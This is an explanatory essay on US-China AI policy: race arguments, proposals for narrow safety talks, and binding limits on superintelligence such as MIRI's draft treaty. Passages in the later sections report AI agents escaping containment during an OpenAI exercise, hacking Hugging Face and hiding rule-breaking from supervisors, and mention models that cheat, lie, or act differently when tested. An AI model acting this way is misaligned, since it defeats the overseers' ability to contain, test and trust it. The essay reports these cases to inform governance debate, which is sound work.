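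The best argument for keeping the American lead first is that American safety rules take time that Chinese companies don't have to spend. David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, made this argument when R1 appeared, saying that Biden's executive order on AI had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same." In the spring of 2026, Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard." Trump was still arguing for unfettered development when Xi came to Washington in September, The Business Times reported, though he had softened by November.

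This approach is still based on the fear of a Chinese lead, but it drops the promise that an American lead would allow more time for safety. If no company has to slow down when its model fails a test, a longer lead only means that American companies develop AI with dangerous abilities sooner.

Its supporters also disagree about chips. Sacks wanted the world to run on American technology and preferred that Chinese models run on American chips. Nvidia agreed and called export controls "misguided." In January 2026, as Trump was easing the ban on selling advanced chips to China, Amodei compared such sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" in an interview (Bloomberg, *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’*, 2026). Sacks and Amodei both wanted the United States to win, but Sacks measured success by how many people used American products, and Amodei by who built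 the most powerful models first.

### Lead first, bargain later

Amodei and Anthropic want the United States to extend its lead and then use it. Anthropic wrote that the country could lock in an advantage of 12 to 24 months by closing loopholes in export controls and stopping Chinese companies from distilling American models. The company supported safety talks with Chinese experts in the meantime, but thought they would be most productive when the United States had "a large capabilities advantage."

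Amodei proposed that democracies form a coalition whose members share chips, coordinate safety rules and defend each other. Members would deny chips and chip-making tools to adversaries. Other countries could join if they accepted the coalition's standards, including a ban on AI-powered repression, and ideally the whole world would eventually join. Those terms would require China to change its political system as well as its AI companies, which makes them much harder for it to accept than a safety agreement.

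In September 2026 Amodei changed his view on speed but not on China. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, because work on preventing risks needed time to keep up. He warned in the same essay that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world," a passage quoted in The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). He also asked Washington to crack down on chip smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centers abroad, as Stan reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). The crackdown would support the slowdown, because a larger lead lets American companies slow down more without falling behind.

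In January 2025 Amodei wrote about keeping chips from China and did not mention an agreement. In November 2026 he proposed principles for American AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. On December 6 he wrote that the United States should not pause AI development alone. He put the chances of China joining a global pause at "very low" but added, "we should try," according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reported that the pause would also have to be verifiable.

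This strategy has no rule for when to start bargaining. While its lead is growing, a country can always expect better terms next year, and once the lead starts to shrink, it may find that it has waited too long. China Books Review's *Before parity* instead assumed that China will catch up and recommended that the United States use its "narrow window" to shape international norms now.

### Tight controls and narrow talks together

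McGuire recommended starting talks immediately but confining them to safety, with American officials refusing to discuss export controls. He saw a shared interest between the two countries in keeping dangerous models from people who might use them to make biological weapons, and thought dealing with such risks would eventually require cooperation. At the same time, the United States would apply "maximum pressure" by closing the remaining ways for Chinese companies to buy, rent or smuggle American chips or make their own with American tools.

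McGuire argued that talks held under pressure would build relationships and prepare for a major agreement, though they would not produce one soon. He rejected two alternatives as gambles: loosening American controls and hoping that China kept its promises, or waiting for an AI disaster frightening enough to change minds in Beijing.

American policy in late 2026 has come close to putting the lead first. Washington agreed to the dialogue and then tightened its chip restrictions in November. Xi still called for coordination on AI risks three days later. But because Bessent handles AI together with trade, it will be hard to keep chips off the agenda.

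One of McGuire's predictions may already be wrong. He called the 2024 promise on nuclear weapons "a class of one" because he saw no other military use of AI that both countries would willingly restrict. If Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting is accurate, the two presidents have since made a promise that covers more than nuclear weapons, though keeping humans involved is a much smaller concession than limiting what AI may do.

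### Is the race an industry story?

Critics object that companies promoted the idea of a race because it was good for business. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, traced how they used it. In 2017 Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at almost any mental task, and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official concluded that the story was "just being used as a sales pitch." In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI." OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission on the AI Action Plan, including as a reason to relax copyright rules on training data.

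In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) updated the criticism, pointing out that Amodei was calling for a slowdown while Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. Export controls also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

In his paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk and governance, argued that a race toward decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that no rival could recover, is a fiction that could become self-fulfilling. As evidence, Transformer's article, which draws on joint research with him, noted that the Chinese government's main plan for the technology, the AI+ Initiative, is about spreading AI through the economy and never mentions AGI. Beijing has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's compute, as a state project to build AGI would require.

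A company's argument can serve its interests and still be true, but those interests are a reason to look for evidence from other sources, and some exists. McGuire made his case from a think tank after working on the problem in government. Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, defended export controls before the Senate as a fellow of the Hudson Institute, another think tank. Chhabra was among the officials behind the 2022 controls, according to Transformer, and worked for Anthropic only later. Transformer itself accepted that some advocates are "true believers with legitimate concerns."

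The companies' interests also conflict. Nvidia and Anthropic both invoke the race, but Nvidia argues for selling chips to China and Anthropic argues against it. AI companies do not always ask for more speed, either. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading developers, including Amodei, asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI down if necessary.

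The evidence about China's plans challenges this case more seriously than the criticism of motives does. It weakens the claim that the United States must hurry because China is rushing toward AGI. It does not remove the danger, since a government that mainly wants AI for its factories can still use it for surveillance and weapons, and its plans can change. American policy could even create the rival that the United States fears. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the US AI Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant there said that the plan's opening line about global dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

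## The case for cooperation on a few shared dangers

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, locks that prevent people from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorization. Americans were safer if nobody could set off a Soviet weapon by accident, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites this as a case of a leading country sharing technology in its own interest. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws the same parallel.

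The argument for limited cooperation on AI is that each country is safer if the other's developers catch dangerous abilities in their models, such as helping with biological weapons, before release. Supporters expect the United States and China to keep competing, and most want to keep export controls out of the talks. They disagree about how much the two governments should try to settle.

### How far the talks should go

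Just before the Beijing summit, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment proposed a narrow agenda in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer 2026). He wanted the governments to start with how to test models for extreme risks. Carmakers crash-test cars before selling them, but AI developers have few standard tests. A model can also change after release as its developer updates it and users discover new abilities. Officials could compare ways to organize red teams, which try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the weaknesses. Singer thought China was readier for this conversation than it had been in Geneva in 2024. Shanghai AI Lab had developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark said their results were similar to his company's.

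*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposed much the same subjects but left less room for bargaining. Under the plan, government specialists would meet regularly to exchange methods for assessing and reducing a short list of risks, including cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and defective code in critical infrastructure. Neither side would adopt a measure in return for a concession, and the two governments would not seek a treaty or even shared norms.

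They also opposed using the talks to push China away from open weights, because Beijing would see that as an attempt to hold back its companies. The governments could still study how to make safeguards in open models harder to remove. Limiting the talks in this way makes them easier to start, but it leaves out the decision that matters most for keeping dangerous models from terrorists, which is whether to publish the weights at all.

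Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, argued for "AI safety in parallel," with talks to help each government reduce risks more effectively. American researchers have more experience with frontier safety, while Chinese regulators have built a system of mandatory registration and testing without dramatically slowing innovation. Talks would also help correct each side's belief that the other was ignoring safety to win.

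Sheehan did not think this required trust. American officials could not take China's word that it tested for a certain danger, but they could tell from a detailed conversation whether their counterparts had thought seriously about it. At a Brookings event in October 2026, he suggested discussing how to test models that behave differently when they recognize a test, and how to build sandboxes (closed computing environments) that can actually contain them. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reported that Kyle Chan of Brookings wanted to begin with "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents, some of it already public.

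Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, was more ambitious. He thought the dialogue could set up a way to manage crises, with red lines agreed in advance. The red lines would cover hacking with AI, biological risks, military escalation by autonomous systems, the theft of models and misuse by non-state actors. MacCarthy and Schonander, who quoted the proposal, replied that red lines would have to wait until the two sides had built some trust.

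Triolo's proposal addresses a problem that exchanges of testing methods do not. If an autonomous hacking tool enters a power grid next month, officials will need to know how the other government will react, and they may not have had years to build trust. But a red line is harder to agree on than a testing method, because each government has to say what it would not tolerate and decide how to respond if the other crosses the line. A line on model theft would also require Chinese officials to discuss espionage that their government denies.

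Triolo also raises the strongest doubt about keeping chips out of the talks. According to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*, he objected that Anthropic had not explained why deeper safety talks would survive "sharper competitive denial." Xi's call in Shenzhen for coordination came soon after the new chip restrictions, but it is only weak evidence against this worry because Xi gave up nothing by making it.

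### Why Trump might suit such talks

In *America First Meets Safety First*, an essay in the magazine AI Frontiers, Brundage and Werner (2025) argued that Trump was better placed to reach an understanding with China than many people assumed. Their premise was that export controls could delay powerful Chinese AI but not prevent it. Ten times as much compute makes a model much less than ten times better, so the United States could not count on staying ahead by building bigger. It would have to live with a capable rival, but the two could compete while working together against catastrophic risks.

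They wrote that in his first term Trump made deals based more on shared interests than on shared values. If Washington no longer put a liberal international order first, disputes over human rights and other issues would be less likely to block an agreement on AI. Trump had also spoken of AI becoming "the rabbit that gets away," which they took as a sign that he understood the danger of losing control of it.

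Trump agreed to a dialogue within about 13 months of the essay, so part of the prediction was right. But Brundage and Werner also expected that the two countries would need commitments each could verify, probably by tracking the use of compute, and the governments have announced no such commitments. Trump likes making deals, so he may also want to trade chips for safety. Sheehan thought the United States should walk away if China wanted only that kind of trade, because a government that treats safety as a concession will do it half-heartedly.

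### Where to begin

Claude Mythos's skill at hacking prompted the two governments to talk, but hacking may be one of the hardest subjects for them to discuss. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* pointed to recent Chinese cyber operations against American infrastructure and suggested that chemical, biological and nuclear risks might be easier to discuss, since neither government wants third parties to have such weapons. CISS, a security research center at Tsinghua University, published an article that also put misuse by non-state actors first.

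The American security think tank CNAS (2026) called military AI the easiest issue to make progress on because both countries want to avoid unintended escalation. The record so far gives this view some support, since the only AI commitment the two governments clearly agreed on before the September summit concerned nuclear weapons. But military talks would do little about terrorists or a model that escapes from a company's data center.

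### Does sharing safety knowledge strengthen the rival?

Many American critics of cooperation worry about theft. Semafor quoted Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, as saying that he doubted China was a trustworthy partner and that a channel on AI would probably "involve intellectual property theft."

The objection would hold even if nobody stole anything, because much safety research also makes AI more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to give answers that people prefer, makes models both safer and more useful. Testing can also reveal ways to improve a model, because testers have to draw out its full abilities to find out how much harm it could do. Telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, so a tester who shares such a trick may be helping the other side get better results from its own models.

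A test for a dangerous ability can also guide someone who wants to build that ability, because it shows whether each new version is getting closer. Reliability also has military value, because commanders are more likely to use an AI system that follows orders. And if American researchers spend a year solving a safety problem and then give China the solution, Chinese researchers can spend that year on something else. For anyone who thinks the American lead keeps the world safe, this is a serious drawback.

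Sheehan answered that Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. This rule of thumb is sensible, but nobody can measure safety in percentages, so officials would need another way to decide what to share.

Bucknall and his 21 co-authors, who include Singer, sorted research by the kind of harm that sharing it could do. They looked for four risks: that cooperation would advance AI capabilities everywhere, that it would help a rival gain ground, that it would expose other national secrets, and that it would give a partner a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They rated four areas of research:

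| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival gain ground | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification: ways to check claims about AI systems | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols: written procedures and best practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure: shared computers and software | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
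| Evaluations: tests of what models can do | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Bucknall and colleagues judged verification and protocols the most suitable for cooperation. Verification mostly confirms a claim a developer has already made. A method for proving how much compute a company used in a training run, for example, does nothing to improve the model. The main risks of verification are that inspectors might learn about a data center's security, or that one side might build a way to fake compliance into the software. The two countries could reduce the second risk by publishing the software and paying outsiders to find flaws.

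Protocols are safer still because they mostly record what both sides already know. They include companies' safety frameworks, a common definition of an AI incident and standards for protecting a model's weights from theft. The danger is more political, since countries sometimes use international standards to favor their own companies.

Infrastructure scored worse because a partner could use shared computers to develop harmful systems. Evaluations also scored worse because a serious test for weapons or hacking requires expert knowledge that governments keep secret. The paper didn't rule out cooperation in either area.

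These ratings are expert judgments of the risks of cooperation, and they leave out its benefits. Protocols may look safe partly because a document that repeats common knowledge does little to help either side. Singer and Sheehan put testing first in their proposals, but according to these ratings, their plans would carry the least risk if officials discussed general procedures and did not test each other's models.

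Singer proposed some of these limits himself. He thought the two sides shouldn't explain how they prompt models to disclose sensitive data, or share the specialist knowledge that developers feed into models in fields such as biology. He also wanted American officials to consult AI companies before the talks, since the companies know best which details would reveal trade secrets, but to remember that the companies have their own interests.

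### An example: comparing tests for biological weapons

Suppose American and Chinese officials each want to know whether the other side's tests would catch a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Neither will hand over its unreleased models or test questions. Each could run its own tests on the same open-weight model, which both already have, and share only the verdicts.

If the American testers called the model high-risk and the Chinese testers called it low-risk, both sides would learn that at least one of them had misjudged the danger, without revealing any test questions. They would have to keep the American verdict confidential, though, because anyone can download the model.

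The two teams could then describe their methods in general terms to find out why they disagree. Perhaps the Chinese team only asked the model written questions, while the American team had 100 untrained volunteers try a harmless laboratory task, 50 with the model and 50 with only a search engine. If 15 people succeeded with the model and 5 without it, the model raised the success rate from 10% to 30%. The Chinese team could add a similar experiment with its own tasks.

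Applying the criteria of Singer and of Bucknall and colleagues, the two governments might decide what to disclose as follows:

| Part of the test | Disclose? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The general danger | Yes | China's public AI safety framework already lists biological misuse |
| The type of test and number of volunteers | Yes | This is ordinary scientific method |
| What happens when a model fails | Yes | This is a protocol and contains no weapons knowledge |
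| The score that counts as failing | Perhaps | It shows how strict the test is, but gives a weapons program a target |
| Techniques for drawing out a model's best performance | No | They could make other models more capable |
| Questions, answers and laboratory tasks | No | They contain specialist knowledge |
| Where the model helped most | No | It would guide an attacker |

A government can keep an AI test secret and still share what it learned about safeguards, as the US government already does for nuclear risks. Asia Society reported that since April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which manages the country's nuclear weapons, has assessed Anthropic's models for these risks in a Top Secret environment. The agency and the company also built classifiers, programs that detect dangerous nuclear requests, and are sharing the method with other developers through an industry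 group. Sharing with domestic companies is, however, much easier than sharing with China.

The failing score would probably cause the most argument. A June 2026 executive order set up a classified benchmark for models' hacking abilities, partly because a public threshold could reveal what the United States can do in cyberspace. Officials might make the same argument about biology. Even if the two governments shared all their methods, neither could tell from that whether the other had used its test on its newest model.

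### What experts have already discussed

American and Chinese experts have discussed these subjects for years in Track II dialogues, meetings of people who do not represent their governments. The Brookings Institution and CISS have run one on AI and national security since October 2019. By January 2025 it had held 11 rounds, in person and in third countries, according to Brookings (2025).

More than 30 people attended the round in Dubai on November 15 and 16, 2025. CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported that they focused on a framework for sorting AI risks into tiers and used specific scenarios to discuss how to manage those risks. They also worked on what each side means by "loss of control" and related terms. In two exercises, they considered threats from non-state actors and AI systems that behave inconsistently. They also discussed how to build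 on the 2024 statement about human control of nuclear weapons.

An incident channel would depend on the work on terms. If an AI agent keeps running for ten minutes after being ordered to stop, one government might report a loss of control and the other might see an ordinary software fault. Even "safety" is hard to translate, because the Chinese word *anquan* can mean both safety and security, as participants in a separate dialogue in Beijing noted in October 2025. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) records their conclusion that the two countries should first make their testing methods interoperable, so that each could use the other's results, rather than try to impose one standard. They also wanted leading AI companies and safety experts to hold their own talks on loss of control, away from diplomatic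 pressure.

Experts have also managed to discuss military dangers. In September 2026, members of a dialogue that helps inform official talks urged both governments to prepare for incidents in which AI disrupts the command of nuclear forces or starts a military cyberattack. In such an incident, leaders might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

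Three American researchers went to Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026 to discuss the risk of losing control of AI. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) described presenting a method, adapted from intelligence work, for spotting warning signs before a crisis. They came home convinced that there was a basis for structured talks.

Most of these accounts come from organizers and participants, who have reason to call their meetings useful. They show that Chinese experts will discuss loss of control in detail, which Chinese officials were reluctant to do in Geneva, but they contain no evidence that officials would now do the same or that any developer has changed a test because of the meetings.

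### Do talks without commitments change anything?

A contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* summarized critics' argument that China has a long record of deception in arms control and military talks, and will use a dialogue on AI as "performative cover" while it complains about export controls. Talks could also do harm if leaders cite them as proof that they are dealing with a danger while companies keep releasing riskier models.

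Weak institutions add to the problem. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has much of the US government's expertise in testing models but cannot block a release, and China has no agency with clear authority to evaluate frontier risks. Officials might therefore learn something useful in a meeting but be unable to act on it. Asia Society warned that support from the two presidents would then produce "a channel rather than a process."

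Supporters reply that some safety measures do not depend on a promise from the other side. A government that learns its test for biological risks misses dangerous models has good reason to fix the test, whatever the other government does. Former US officials also told Chow (2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*) that talks would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials would learn about the United States too.

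Both sides of this argument cite the 2024 nuclear statement. MacCarthy and Schonander wrote that neither country made its restraint conditional on the other's, which suggests that the statement changed little. But Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* pointed out that the statement took more than a year to negotiate, and that Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere. China agreed even though this exposed a difference with Russia, which is some evidence that talks can change Beijing's position, at least where agreeing does it little harm at home.

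The reply is weakest where a government would lose by acting alone. The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, argued before the September summit that researchers most needed time to learn how to control advanced AI, and that the two countries should help give them that time. Even if shared testing methods showed both governments that their newest models were becoming hard to control, each would hesitate to stop training if it expected the other to continue. Sheehan conceded that parallel action "might well prove insufficient," depending on how the technology develops, and that the two countries would then have to adapt quickly.

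## The case for binding limits on the most advanced AI

Some researchers and politicians think parallel action by the United States and China cannot stop a race toward superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. They want a binding agreement that would keep both countries from building it until someone knows how to control it.

### Why both countries would have to stop

Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins," according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Supporters of binding limits think nobody would win, because a superintelligence that its developer could not control would threaten the developer's own country as much as the rival's.

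The most detailed version of this case is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that has long warned about losing control of AI. They explained that developers do not write a model's behavior line by line, and that nobody can tell from its weights how it will act in a new situation. Developers already struggle to stop their models from lying or cheating on tasks. A superintelligence with the wrong goals might kill people to keep them from building a competitor, or as a side effect of pursuing something else.

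An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 gave this worry some support. During a safety exercise, more than 1,000 of the company's AI agents escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The agents were working on an assignment, not trying to seize power, but they told each other that they were breaking their supervisors' rules and tried to hide it.

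That is far short of human extinction, and experts disagree about how likely extinction is. Scher and colleagues cited a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI comes to outperform people at every task.

Company leaders have said they would slow down if others did. In early 2026 Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were pausing too. Amodei made a similar remark a month later, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Scher and colleagues estimated that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, a third country would probably catch up within a couple of years.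 So the limits would have to bind those two countries first and then everyone else, and each side would need to be able to check that the other was complying.

The treaty includes checks because some leaders may believe that their own scientists can control superintelligence, or fear that the other side's leaders believe this. If both governments were certain that superintelligence would destroy whoever built it, neither would want to cheat, and the treaty would hardly need inspectors.

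### The terms of MIRI's draft

MIRI's draft treaty has 15 articles. Its members would promise not to build superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They would also promise not to do anything that brings it materially closer. Nobody can safely test a model for that ability, so the draft mostly limits things that are easier to measure, beginning with the size of training runs:

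| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it at the site, and it may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

These rules would have prohibited DeepSeek's V3, whose training used more than three times the limit. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. People could keep using those models but could not greatly improve them with more training. The draft allows exemptions, such as for medical technology, self-driving cars and safety tests.

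Within 120 days, each country would have to locate every chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s and place it in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Each government would file a register of the chips' locations, types and quantities, update it every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Private owners could keep ownership of their chips and use them remotely.

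The 16-chip limit follows from the training limits. Running efficiently, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. A data center with 100,000 of them could perform 10²⁴ in less than three hours. Inspectors would therefore monitor what large clusters were doing and track new chips from the factory. Countries outside the agreement would generally be unable to buy AI chips or the machines that make them.

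The draft also restricts research, which Scher and colleagues say is normally a bad idea. They consider it necessary because better methods cut the operations needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could train it without permission. The draft would restrict work on more efficient training of general-purpose AI, on training spread across many small sites, and on better AI chips. Research on specific uses, such as drug discovery, could continue. Each country would penalize violations, and American and Chinese officials could interview researchers in both countries. The closest precedent is a US law of 1946 that made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when private scientists discovered it.

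The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement, and each could veto any decision by the council's technical staff. This protects each country from the other, but because a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site needs the council's consensus, each could also block an inspection on its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its intelligence services, which under the draft both are expected to use anyway.

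If a country broke the rules, the others would normally begin with diplomacy and sanctions. As a last resort, the draft lets any member sabotage the project through hacking, seize its chips or attack the data center. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large clusters first. The other members could still use force if it later tried to build superintelligence.

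The halt would last until researchers had a multi-year record of solving control problems and governments could prevent misuse, which might take decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledged that no government was ready to sign such a treaty, so they sketched a path toward it. The two presidents might begin by promising not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids or hospitals. Secure lines between officials and advance notice of large training runs would come next, followed by limits. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up in September 2026 would fit the early stages of this plan.

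The draft may already be too weak. It assumes that using existing models does not greatly speed up progress toward superintelligence, an assumption that seemed reasonable in August 2025. A little over a year later, Axios reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company's new model Astra might qualify as AGI. If models already in use can do much of the work of AI researchers, inspectors would also have to monitor what people ask those models to do, which is harder than spotting a large training run.

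### A pause that depends on test results

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposed a treaty that would require a country to pause development of a model if government safety institutes found an unacceptable risk of loss of control, misuse or another failure. Companies could otherwise continue to build larger models. The institutes would set a compute threshold and examine every model above it, including military ones. They would test each model several times during development, with access to its inner workings, and could require the developer to present evidence that the risks were low enough.

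Here, unlike in MIRI's draft, a compute threshold determines which models the institutes examine, and the test results determine which ones must stop. Scholefield and colleagues did not specify a number for the threshold. The proposals they reviewed set thresholds ranging from 10²¹ FLOP, by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, to 10²⁵ FLOP, by the campaign group PauseAI. Some of those proposals would let a joint international laboratory train larger models than anyone else could, an exemption that Scholefield and colleagues left out.

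Governments would probably accept this treaty more readily than MIRI's. A government that doubts the danger could sign it expecting never to have to pause, and companies could keep selling better models in the meantime. But the treaty would depend on tests that even the testers do not fully trust. The UK's safety institute has said that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe, and a model may behave well only because it recognizes that it is being tested. Tests might also reveal a danger just when the model has become most valuable to its developer and its government.

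Scher and colleagues rejected delaying a pause because nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear. A dangerous model might exist before anyone noticed the danger, and governments would then have to keep people from using or stealing it. The choice between the two treaties therefore depends mainly on whether warning signs would appear early enough. If they would, MIRI's draft gives up many years of progress unnecessarily.

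### Calls from scientists and the public

Several groups have called for limits without drafting a treaty. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together leading Chinese and Western scientists. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed five red lines. They said AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on their own, or deceive their makers about any of this. In Shanghai in July 2025, participants called for red lines that countries could verify.

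The Call for AI Red Lines, published in September 2025 with more than 200 prominent signatories, urged governments to agree on enforceable international red lines by the end of 2026. As of early December 2026, the United States and China had not done so.

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 went further than red lines, which forbid certain behavior. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Tens of thousands of people signed it within months. It did not explain who would decide whether scientists had reached a consensus.

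On April 29, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, held a public discussion at the Capitol about the danger of losing control of AI. It lasted about 75 minutes, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026). Max Tegmark of MIT and David Krueger of the University of Montreal took part in person. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance joined by video. Responsible Statecraft reported that Krueger thought companies could build superintelligence within five years.

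In the transcript published in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, Zeng said that he, Xue and Tegmark had all backed the superintelligence statement, and that scientists had no evidence they could keep a superintelligent system safe. He also thought it might be mathematically impossible to prove an AI 100% safe. If he is right, a ban that required such proof before it could be lifted would never end, and someone would have to decide how much risk to accept.

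Xue was more cautious. At the panel, he suggested that the two countries look for "safe zones" where their interests overlap, such as safety standards, but he did not propose a treaty. Both men have helped draft principles for governing AI in China, so their views carry some weight there, but they were not speaking for the government.

The panel angered people who want to keep the American lead. Bessent was responding to it when he warned about letting another country set the global standard. Representative Pat Harrigan, a Republican, objected that China was locking down its own AI companies while Sanders offered it "a seat at the table," according to Fox News. Sanders replied that if Trump could sit down with Xi, scientists from the two countries could sit down with each other (Semafor, *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI*, 2026). Before the Beijing summit two weeks later, he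 asked both presidents to let leading scientists share technical information and develop red lines together (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*).

### A ban that would start in the United States

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence on September 23, 2026, while Xi was in the United States. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before building a model and get approval before releasing it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the sponsors' summary, lists a maximum sentence of 20 years in prison for violators and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. The bill would direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent other countries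 from building superintelligence.

The bill would begin an American pause whether or not China agreed to one, which departs from the argument that limits must bind both countries. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, opposed a mandatory pause without an international agreement. He said no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own appetite for risk, Roll Call reported. That is a good reason to regulate American companies, but it does not address the worry that China would catch up.

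Other politicians asked for less. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards." Any treaty would need the Senate's approval.

On the day the bill appeared, Amodei and Sam Altman asked the UN Security Council for safeguards. Amodei wanted countries to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to adopt common testing standards (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be*). Kratsios, speaking for the United States, replied that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or create new global institutions. Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*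 (2026), he welcomed the leaders' calls for slower development but wrote that the situation urgently required practical solutions.

### What a halt would cost

A long halt could delay new medicines and other benefits for people who need them now. Scher and colleagues acknowledged that their draft would mean giving up useful abilities, hurting companies and financial markets, and ending the American lead. They argued that people could still use existing models and build specialized ones, and that no other industry would be allowed to take a 10% risk of killing everyone.

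The reply is convincing if the risk is near 10% and a halt would greatly reduce it. If the risk is one in a thousand, or if decades of research would leave superintelligence no easier to control, the lost benefits matter much more. Scher and colleagues thought a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but could also be too short. A government that is unsure might accept a five-year pause and then review the evidence, but the draft has no end date and can change only if both Washington and Beijing agree.

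### Two governments in charge

Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would decide which other countries could join the council, how large a model anyone could train and which research was legal. Countries that refused to join could not buy AI chips from members, and those that joined could suggest amendments but not vote on them. By contrast, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has a board of 35 countries. Governments could also target their critics using the powers to track chips and question researchers.

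Scher and colleagues answered that having no agreement would be worse. They expected that a private company would then build superintelligence, and one to ten people might control it. Their draft also requires members to protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. This is a reasonable defense of having some agreement, but it does not explain why only two governments should run it. If those governments later used the rules to protect their own companies from competitors in India or France, nobody else could overrule them.

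### No agreed danger level

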